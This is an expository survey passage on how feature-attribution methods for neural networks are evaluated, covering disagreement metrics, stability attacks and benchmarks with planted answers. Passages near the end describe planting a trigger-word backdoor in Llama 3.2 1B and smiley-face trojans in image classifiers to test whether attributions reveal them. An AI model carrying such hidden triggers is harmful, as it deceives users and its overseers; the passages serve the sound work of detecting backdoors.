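Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are supposed to approximate the same quantity, but their correlation on DistilBERT is near zero, which is a reason not to treat them as interchangeable. Multiplication inside the network may be part of the cause. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverges from Integrated Gradients, and loses completeness, when a network multiplies activations together. But LSTMs also multiply activations, so this can't be the whole explanation.

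Neely and colleagues observed that if agreement measured quality, at most one of these methods could be close to ideal. They preferred to give up agreement as a measure of quality. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) presented the experiment again in *A Song of (Dis)agreement* and called on researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention. They doubted that a single ideal ranking exists, because a list of scores captures only part of what a model does and several lists might be equally faithful.

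They also showed that tau can be low when maps look alike. For one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", yet the average tau was 0.01. This happens because tau gives every pair of words the same weight. In a 20-word review, suppose two methods agree exactly on the two most important words and put the other 18 in unrelated orders. Of the 190 pairs, 37 include at least one of the top two words, and the methods agree on all of these. On the other 153 pairs, agreements and disagreements cancel on average, so tau is about 37/190, or 0.19. That low score would mislead someone who cared only about the top two words.

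The 2022 paper instead suggests asking people whether the explanations match their intuition, along with other diagnostic tests. Asking people measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

### How practitioners see disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists in American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had run into disagreements. All but one thought that score sizes could not be compared across methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One described two explanations of a refused loan, with a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal in one and against it in the other.

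The team turned these concerns into six measures. Four of them look only at each method's $k$ highest-scoring features, ignoring signs when ranking them. If $T_k(\phi)$ is that set, the simplest measure is

$$\text{Feature agreement} = \frac{|T_k(\phi_1) \cap T_k(\phi_2)|}{k}$$

Their main tabular dataset, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants with seven features, and they set $k$ to 5. With so few features, unrelated rankings overlap a great deal. The last column gives the average score that two random rankings with random signs would get.

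| Measure | What it counts | Random rankings, 5 of 7 features |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top sets | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement | Same feature in the same position | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 0.36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Same feature, position and sign | 0.07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.50 |

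Krishna and colleagues found that methods tended to score somewhat higher on feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than on the other measures. Random rankings also score highest on these two measures, so the difference may have little to do with the methods. Chance agreement also affects comparisons between datasets. Methods disagreed more on German Credit, which has 20 features, and the team suggested that the larger number of possible rankings was one reason.

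One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP (an approximation to SHAP that runs the model on altered inputs), the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. On the COMPAS dataset, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed, as expected, since the first pair measures how sensitive the output is to each feature and the second measures how much each feature contributes to the output. On news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.

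For images, agreement varied with the type of feature scored. LIME and KernelSHAP, which both scored superpixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also differ in method, so these figures don't show how much of the gap comes from scoring larger regions.

The team also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Krishna and colleagues report that 86% of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements at work, but only 14 people answered.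 Two of them proposed measuring fidelity to the model.

### Where disagreement comes from

Recent work tries to separate the causes of disagreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement is informative only when two methods share a baseline, a path, a distribution of altered inputs and a value function, which defines the model's output when some features are missing. By this standard, a conflict between the plain gradient and KernelSHAP reveals little. But if Integrated Gradients gives different rankings on repeated runs with identical settings, something is wrong with the method or its implementation. A user who finds that two methods conflict should first check that both explain the same output number and score the same features.

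*GRANITE* (2026) similarly limits disagreement to differences that come from how methods fill in missing features or divide up the effects of interactions. It then searches for regions of the data where explanations agree. Even a feature that enters the model linearly can get conflicting scores if it is related to other features and the methods fill in missing features differently.

A single method can also give different attributions for the same input, depending on its settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) studies this for models that detect floods in radar images, where the attributions depend on what replaces the hidden parts of the image. Ancona and colleagues had earlier noticed that, for one photograph, the occlusion map focused on the main subject only when they used large grey patches.

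Disagreement can also come from the models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared explanations from different models that made the same prediction for the same input. Across 20 datasets, 76.8% of these pairs differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% shared none. In a case study on census data, sex could appear among the top three features for logistic regression but not for a tree-based model that made the same prediction. An auditor looking for discrimination would then flag one model and not the other. The two models may use sex differently, so a low correlation between their explanations could be what a faithful method should produce.

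### When agreement is a mathematical identity

If several methods agree, it is tempting to treat them as independent witnesses. Ancona and colleagues proved that some of them are the same method under another name. They showed that gradient times input, LRP-ε and DeepLIFT's standard rule, called Rescale, all multiply the input, or its difference from the baseline, by a modified gradient. The only difference is the factor that each method applies at a neuron with activation function $h$:

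| Method | Factor at each neuron |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $h'(z)$ |
| LRP-ε | $h(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | $\big(h(z) - h(z')\big)/(z - z')$ |

Here $z$ is the value going into the activation function for the actual input, $z'$ is the value for the baseline, and LRP's small constant is negligible. For a ReLU, $h(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the derivative. LRP-ε and gradient times input are therefore identical on a ReLU network. If the network also has no biases and the baseline is zero, every $z'$ is zero, and DeepLIFT's factor becomes $h(z)/z$ as well. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion about LRP-ε and gradient times input with a different derivation.

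Integrated Gradients gives the same result as these methods under the same conditions. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, and the gradient stays the same along the line from zero to the input. The average gradient along that line therefore equals the gradient at the input.

A single bias term can make the methods disagree. For $f = \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ at $x = 3$, gradient times input and LRP-ε both give 3, while DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline both give 2, which is how much the output rises from the baseline. A vote among the four would be tied, with each side made up of two nearly identical methods.

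Methods that always give the same scores are also wrong in the same cases. For example, $f = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - 10x_2)$ has no bias, and its output and gradient are both zero at the input (3, 1), so all four methods give both features a score of zero. But if $x_2$ were zero, the output would be 3. Shapley averaging from a zero baseline gives $x_1$ a score of 1.5 and $x_2$ a score of −1.5, which shows that $x_2$ cancels the effect of $x_1$.

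Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) observed this problem in *XAI-Units*, a set of small models with known behaviour. On a hand-built network in which some features cancel others, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients all had an average squared error of 0.175, compared with 0.055 for a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling. On networks trained to do the same task, the errors of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients fell to about 0.06, close to the sampling method's 0.068. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so that fewer gradients are zero.

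### How far low agreement limits accuracy

Low agreement tells us more than high agreement does, provided there is one true map for both methods to find. Let $r$ be the correlation between two methods' maps, and let $a$ and $b$ be their correlations with the true map. Together, these make up a correlation matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & r & a \\ r & 1 & b \\ a & b & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix can't be negative, because some weighted sum of the three maps would then have a negative variance. Written out, this requires

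$$1 + 2rab - r^2 - a^2 - b^2 \ge 0$$

If both methods are equally accurate, with $a = b = s$, the left side factors into $(1 - r)(1 + r - 2s^2)$. For any $r$ below 1, it follows that

$$s \le \sqrt{\frac{1 + r}{2}}$$

Unequal accuracy doesn't raise the limit. If $a = m + d$ and $b = m - d$, the condition becomes $2(1-r)m^2 + 2(1+r)d^2 \le 1 - r^2$. The maximum possible average accuracy $m$ occurs when $d$ is zero, so the two methods can't both exceed the limit.

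| Correlation between the two maps | Highest accuracy both can reach | Highest accuracy of one if the other reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The limit also holds for Kendall's tau, which is a correlation between two lists that record the order of each pair of items as 1 or −1. The limit is loose enough that, even at Jain and Wallace's lowest figure for attention and gradients, 0.08, both could correlate with the true ranking at 0.73. At their more typical value of about 0.4, both could correlate with it at 0.84.

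The limit tightens with more methods. By the same reasoning, the average correlation of three methods with the true ranking can't exceed $\sqrt{(1 + 2\bar{r})/3}$, where $\bar{r}$ is their average correlation with each other. On pairs of Quora questions, LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had an average tau of 0.07 with each other on DistilBERT, so their average correlation with any single true ranking was at most 0.62.

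High agreement doesn't guarantee that either method is accurate. Two maps that correlate with each other at 0.9 may both correlate with the true map at 0.97, at zero or even at −0.97. Low agreement also doesn't show which method is less accurate. If the methods measure different quantities, each has its own true map and the limit doesn't apply. In the first section's example, the gradient and gradient times input had a correlation of −1 although both were correct.

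### Small changes to the input

Stability checks test whether an attribution map stays similar when the input changes in a way that shouldn't matter. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for imperceptible changes to photographs that altered the attribution map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on 512 ImageNet photographs that the SqueezeNet network had classified correctly.

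One attack lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass. A third pushed the highlights into a chosen region. In a photograph of a trailer truck, it moved them to a cloud above the truck. The attacks took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the map most.

Ghorbani and colleagues measured how much the maps changed using Spearman correlation and the overlap between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after the image was altered. Randomly raising or lowering every pixel by 8 units was enough to reduce the average overlap to below 30% for all three methods, although the overall shape of the maps did not change much. Deliberate attacks lowered both measures much further. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

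The correlation didn't fully reflect the changes viewers saw. The first two attacks had similar effects on the correlation, but moving the centre of mass changed the maps' appearance more. The distance the centre moved matched viewers' impressions better than either similarity measure.

To explain the fragility, the team approximated the change in the gradient after a small change $\delta$ to the input:

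$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. A linear model has no curvature, so its gradient map is perfectly stable. For a model with one nonlinear unit, $f = g(w^\top x)$, they showed that the relative change in a pixel's score is

$$\frac{w^\top \delta \; g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Many tiny changes can add up in $w^\top\delta$, so the effect can grow with the number of pixels. But $w^\top\delta$ is the same for every pixel, so all the scores grow or shrink together, and their ranking and correlation stay the same. The ranking can change only if the function has pieces that slope in different directions, and deep networks have many such pieces.

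### Whose instability is it?

The function $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ has two such pieces. Its gradient is (1, 0) at the input (1.01, 1.00) and (0, 1) at (1.00, 1.01). The inputs are nearly identical and the output is the same, yet the rank correlation between the maps is −1. Both gradients are correct, because only the larger feature affects the output when the changes are small enough. Ghorbani and colleagues likewise say that the maps in their results correctly describe the network's sensitivity at each input, and that the network itself is fragile.

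Shapley averaging from a zero baseline gives about (0.51, 0.50) for the first input and (0.50, 0.51) for the second. The scores barely differ, but their rank correlation is also −1. A rank correlation can therefore make a stable method look unstable when features are almost tied.

Lee and colleagues include a similar case based on functions such as $\text{ReLU}(x - 100)$, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1 at $x = 100$ while the output hardly changes. On trained networks, their measure of the largest change in the attributions averaged 96.6 for gradient times input and 1.0 for sampled Shapley values. The benchmark has no correct scores for this case, so the result doesn't show whether the steadier method was also more accurate.

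Stability matters more for some uses than for others. A doctor who uses a map to choose where to take a biopsy needs to know that an invisible change to the image could move the highlight, even if the network causes the move rather than the method. To judge the method itself, a tester can run the patch-deletion comparison from the previous section on the two images instead of on two networks.

### What each check rewards

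Stability and randomization tests use the same correlation to compare maps, but a high correlation is a good result in a stability test and a bad one in a randomization test. A method can score well on either test without explaining anything about the model.

| Useless method | Correlation between similar inputs | Correlation after randomizing the network |
|---|---|---|
| The same bright spot for every image | 1 (best) | 1 (worst) |
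| Edge detector | Close to 1 (good) | 1 (worst) |
| New random scores on every run | About 0 (bad) | About 0 (best) |
| Random scores seeded by the network's weights | 1 (best) | About 0 (best) |

Requiring a method to pass both tests would eliminate the first three. The fourth, which appeared in the previous section, passes both because its scores depend only on the weights. Comparing two unrelated photographs would reveal this, since they would get the same map. But if the seed also included the predicted class, photographs of different classes would get different maps, and small changes that don't change the prediction would still have no effect on the map. A removal test would detect this version too, because deleting its top-ranked pixels would have no more effect, on average, than deleting pixels at random.

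## Tests in which the right answer is planted

Nobody knows the correct attributions for a network trained on ordinary data, but an experimenter can build a task or a network so that part of the answer is known in advance. Yona and Greenfeld's half-deleted digits were one such task. Experimenters can test attribution methods directly against the planted answer. They can also test the indirect checks, by seeing whether the methods that do well on a randomization or removal test also find the planted answer.

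### Forcing a network to use a known feature

Adding a time stamp to the X-rays of cancer patients doesn't guarantee that a network will use it, because the tissue also predicts the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues solve this by first making the original images less useful. In a task with two classes, they keep each image's label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A network that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

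$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the labels are coin tosses, and nothing in the original images predicts them.

The second step is to alter the images according to their new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every image labelled positive. A network that does better than $p^*$ on new images must be using the watermark. On 200 test images, a network that guessed would reach 95% accuracy by luck less than once in $10^{43}$ attempts.

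The third step is to decide where the attribution should fall. A network can recognise the negative class by the absence of a watermark, so the place where the watermark would have been matters in those images too. Zhou and colleagues therefore combine all the regions that any of the alterations could affect into one region $F$, and measure the share of the attribution inside it:

$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

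If a network is almost always right, a faithful map should score close to 100%, because nothing outside the region could have helped the network. A map of random importance values scores at the chance level, which is the region's share of the image area.

### How much attribution landed on the planted feature

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers, each on photographs of two similar bird species with randomly assigned labels. Each dataset contained one of five artefacts: blurring around the edges, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours, a stripe of noise or a watermark. About 70 of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, and they used these to test the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a version of SHAP.

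No method consistently placed close to 100% of its attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image. The average pixel inside the region therefore scored roughly three times as much as one outside, but nearly a third of the attribution went to pixels that could not explain the network's accuracy.

They also tested attention weights in a BiLSTM that classified beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. In two harder versions, the articles in only one half of each review matched the label, while those in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word. The network was right more than 97% of the time in every version, so it must have used the articles that matched the label. The table shows averages over 11 training runs.

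| Articles that predict the label | Attention on them | Chance level | Attention on misleading articles | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.3% | 7.9% | None present | None present |
| First half of the review | 15.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Second half of the review | 12.0% | 3.8% | 12.6% | 4.1% |

In the last version, the misleading articles got as much attention as the ones that determined the answer. The results also varied widely between runs. One network attended almost only to the predictive articles in the first half, but ten more training runs did not reliably repeat this. Attention on another word may still reflect an article's influence through the mixing that Jain and Wallace suspected.

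The image maps also often detected a watermark better when it was present than when its absence determined the prediction. SHAP's scores for watermarks rose as the watermarks became more visible, although people most need help with artefacts that are hard to see.

### The network may solve the task another way

*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) objects that planting a feature in the data does not determine what a network learns. Equally accurate models can use different information, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

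In one experiment, a network learned to classify a dataset of just two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had two round objects in similar positions. When shown the objects separately, the network classified the edge objects correctly every time but could only guess from the central ones. An experimenter who assumed that it used both objects would penalise a correct map for leaving out the centre.

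This objection applies less to Zhou and colleagues' measure, which penalises only attribution outside the planted region. If a network uses one corner of the watermark, the score should still be near 100%. But the measure can't show whether a map missed something inside the region.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. In their main task, the network identifies the most common of four colours scattered over a dark background. Its first layers use ReLUs to recognise whole numbers:

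$$I_{>i}(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x - i) - \text{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

$$I_N(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

For whole numbers, the first function outputs 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, so the second outputs 1 only if $x = N$. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network detects the colour $(R, G, B)$ with

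$$C(r, g, b) = \text{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

Each detection is 1 only if all three numbers match. Later layers add up the detections, so each pixel raises the count for its colour by one. The correct map gives every pixel of the winning colour the same positive score, every pixel of the other colours the same negative score, and the background zero.

The team scored maps with F1, which combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on relevant pixels) with recall (how fully it covers them). A method needed at least 0.5 to pass. The settings often decided the result:

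- Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline of (0, 0, 0) and passed with the true background colour, (20, 20, 20), which looks almost the same.
- LIME passed or failed depending on the algorithm that divided the image into superpixels.
- DeepSHAP found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the team ignored signs.

The pass mark is a matter of choice, and one version of LIME passed at 0.5 but failed at 0.6.

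### Checking removal tests against the planted answer

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct map, they could also evaluate removal tests. They gave one version of the network extra channels that respond to any unfamiliar colour and disrupt the count, to imitate how a trained network may behave on unnatural inputs. They then ranked the attribution methods by each removal test and computed each ranking's Spearman correlation with the ranking by F1.

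| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupted by unfamiliar colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Not disrupted | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The first row does not match the paper's appendix, where the rankings of eight methods give correlations of −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02. Even the published figures are weak evidence, because a correlation of 0.65 between two rankings of eight items is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

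Removal tests did much better in another of their tasks, in which a network counted white pixels on a black background and output the remainder after dividing the count by a fixed number. Adapted versions of the three tests replaced pixels with the true background colour, and their rankings had correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 with the ranking by planted answers. The comparison included random and constant maps, which are easy to rank last, but the result still suggests that removal tests can identify good methods when the network treats the replaced pixels as absent. For a trained network, nobody knows which replacement has that effect.

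### Controlling which regions can reach the output

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) keep the trained weights but restrict what each output can depend on. Their test, DiFull, uses a two-by-two grid of photographs. Each photograph passes through the network's convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part that turns detected features into class scores. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so the test can catch methods that highlight everything resembling that class.

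The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, so a uniform map scores 25%. For comparison, Rao and colleagues also ran an older test in which the network processes the whole grid at once. There, the gradient-based methods they applied to the pixels put positive scores outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. But the network could have been using the other photographs. For instance, two dogs of different breeds share many features, so a map that highlights both may be faithful.

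In DiFull, the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients scored nearly perfectly. The output doesn't depend on the disconnected pixels, so the gradients at those pixels are exactly zero.

Grad-CAM highlighted both copies of the repeated class. It weights each feature map by the gradient averaged over the whole grid, which discards the gradient's location. Suppose a feature map detects dogs' ears and is 1 in both dog photographs and 0 elsewhere. If the gradient is 1 in the top-left quarter and 0 in the rest, the weight is 0.25, and both dogs get a score of 0.25. Half the attribution then falls on a photograph that could not have affected the output.

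Grad-CAM did better than the gradient-based methods on the older test partly because people usually apply it to the last convolutional layer, where it has less of the network to explain. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to that layer, those methods located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did.

Blurring the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients also improved the results on the older test. On VGG-11, blurring raised the correlation between the scores of Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM across images from 0.34 to 0.80. The blurred maps would therefore do better on an agreement check, but on DiFull, blurring slightly lowered the score of Integrated Gradients, and Grad-CAM was one of the methods that made definite errors.

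DiFull can only detect scores given to photographs that couldn't have affected the output. A method that scattered random scores over the correct photograph and left the others blank would get a perfect score, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't judge scores within that photograph.

### One behaviour at a time

Lee and colleagues designed XAI-Units to test one behaviour at a time, much as programmers test each function of a program separately. When a hand-built network computed a weighted sum, all seven methods tested were almost exactly right. In another test, the value zero carries information, as a heart rate of zero would. Gradient times input multiplies by the input, so it always gives a zero input a score of zero. Its average squared error was 11.9, while the other methods had errors of 0.004 or less.

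The benchmark also showed that a poor result can come from faulty code as well as from the method or the model. DeepLIFT did very badly on a network with features that could not affect its prediction, with an error of 62.9 where zero was perfect. This happened because Captum, a widely used library of attribution methods, applied one of DeepLIFT's steps in the wrong place. With that step corrected, the error fell to zero.

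Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model, to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. They also trained a second version that did so more reliably. The table shows the share of attribution that fell on the trigger word.

| Method | First version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.057 | 0.669 |
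| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Replacing one word at a time got a perfect score because the task suits the method well. Only replacing the trigger changes the more reliable model's response. Integrated Gradients may have done badly because its path runs through embeddings that don't correspond to any word.

The low scores in the first column are harder to interpret because that model may have relied on other words too, so the trigger may not be the whole right answer. The same doubt applies to the image tests. A vision transformer (an image network built on attention) learned to recognise shapes on uninformative backgrounds, and about 70% of the attribution fell on the shape, compared with about 95% for a convolutional network. But the transformer's accuracy was only 82%, so the background may really have influenced its output.

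### Can attributions reveal a faulty model?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues planted faults that a developer might want to find. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs using pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds correctly. They compared each attribution map with a mask that marked the whole background, and none of the animal, as important. For most of the 15 methods, the maps' structural similarity (SSIM) to the mask was between 0.4 and 0.7, while random maps scored about zero. They concluded that attributions can reveal this fault.

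The results call for caution for two reasons. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the same data could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone, so the background may not be the only correct answer. The scores also depended on the mask. VarGrad scored 0.075 with the first mask but 0.98, the highest of all, with the second. The team made the second mask from the method's own map of the empty background, so a high score partly shows that the method is consistent with itself.

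Attributions were less useful for finding mislabelled training data. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels and compared maps from networks that had learned the right or the wrong label for the same picture. The maps' structural similarity (SSIM) was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer would have had little chance of spotting the errors from them.

In one study, 54 people played the role of quality testers at a company selling a dog-breed classifier. After seeing the model's predictions and attribution maps, they rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the second model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it.

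### Finding planted trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) argue that interpretability tools should be judged by whether they help people find bugs. They planted trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong answer when the input contains a trigger. For one trojan, they pasted a smiley face into 1 in 3,000 training images and labelled those images "bullfrog". Adding the face to new images made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

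Casper and colleagues applied 16 attribution methods to images containing a trigger patch, and correlated each attribution map with the area the patch covered. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector. This result is damaging because trojans are unusually strong associations and the tester had already supplied an image containing the trigger.

A low correlation can understate a map's accuracy, because the network may use only part of the patch, such as the eyes and mouth. The patch covers about 8% of the image. If the network used a quarter of the patch and a map highlighted exactly those pixels, the map's correlation with the whole patch would be only 0.48. But this doesn't account for maps scoring lower than an edge detector, which is scored the same way and also highlights edges elsewhere in the picture.

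There are reasons beyond these scores to judge tools by their usefulness. An attribution method can only explain existing inputs, so it can't reveal a trigger that is missing from the data. If the data do contain the trigger, looking at which images the network gets wrong may work just as well. Casper and colleagues found that methods that generate new images to provoke a chosen output were more practical for debugging, though these also had much room for improvement. They consider finding trojans one source of evidence about a tool's value, but not a sufficient measure of it. A faithful map may be useless for finding bugs, so a method that does poorly by this standard is not always unfaithful.

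### Guided backpropagation under two kinds of test

If the randomization test identifies the better methods, the methods that pass it should also do better when the right answer is known. The table compares four methods. The third column ranks them by F1 on the colour-counting network, and the last gives their SSIM with the mask of the whole background in the birds-and-dogs task.

| Method | Map after randomizing the upper layers | DiFull | Colour counting | Planted background |
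|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Nearly perfect | Not tested | 0.62 |
| Guided backpropagation | Barely changes | Nearly perfect | 3rd of 8 | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the measure | Nearly perfect | 7th of 8 | 0.70 |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Highlights a disconnected copy | 8th of 8 | Not tested |

Guided backpropagation does worst on the randomization test but about as well as the plain gradient on the two tests with planted answers that include both methods. Grad-CAM passes the randomization test but does worst on the two tests with planted answers that include it. It came last in colour counting partly because its maps are blurry, and it passed Zhang and colleagues' test once they blurred the correct answer to match. Blur does not contribute to its error on DiFull.

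The randomization test may still be right about guided backpropagation. The main complaint was that the method loses information from the later layers, which combine features into class scores, and these planted tests give it little opportunity to fail in that way. DiFull physically separates the photographs, and the hand-built network keeps each colour in its own channel from detection to counting, so signals for different colours never mix as they would in most trained networks.

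In the debugging study by Adebayo and colleagues, guided backpropagation highlighted the planted background but could not reveal damaged weights in the upper layers. A developer could reasonably use it to check whether a model relies on the background, but not to check for damaged weights.

### Does failure on an easy case count?

One objection to planted answers is that the models differ from the ones people want to explain. Zhang and colleagues concede that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and Lee and colleagues say the same of theirs. Planted features also tend to be compact and decisive, while an ordinary network may combine weak evidence from across an image.

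Zhang and colleagues reply that people present attribution methods as suitable for a whole class $\mathcal{F}$ of models. If $M$ measures the faithfulness of method $A$ on model $f$, and $\gamma$ is the lowest acceptable score, that claim amounts to

$$M(A, f) \ge \gamma \quad \text{for every } f \in \mathcal{F}$$

One failure refutes the claim, however artificial the model, while a pass on one model establishes very little.

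In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) argue that a method that does poorly on simple, transparent models should not be expected to do well on more complicated ones. They tested LIME, SHAP and three other methods on 2,000 formulas that are sums of separate terms, so each term's correct contribution is its value. SHAP did best, but every method got worse as the formulas gained features and interactions.

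Some of these errors come from the definition of the correct answer. If one term is $x^2$ and $x = 3$, the correct contribution is 9. A linear model fitted very close to that point has a slope of 6, and slope times value gives 18. LIME would get a large error even though it describes the slope accurately, while SHAP's definition matches the one in the test.

The reply rebuts a claim that a method is reliable in general, but it helps less in predicting how the method will do on a particular network. In Lee and colleagues' test with conflicting features, for example, Integrated Gradients did much better on trained networks than on the hand-built one. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before analysing the real model, developers train models that are guaranteed to use a known feature and check that their chosen attribution method finds it. A hospital could do this with its own X-rays and network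 architecture. It would need to plant faint artefacts as well as obvious ones, because a method that finds a large time stamp may still miss a slight blur.
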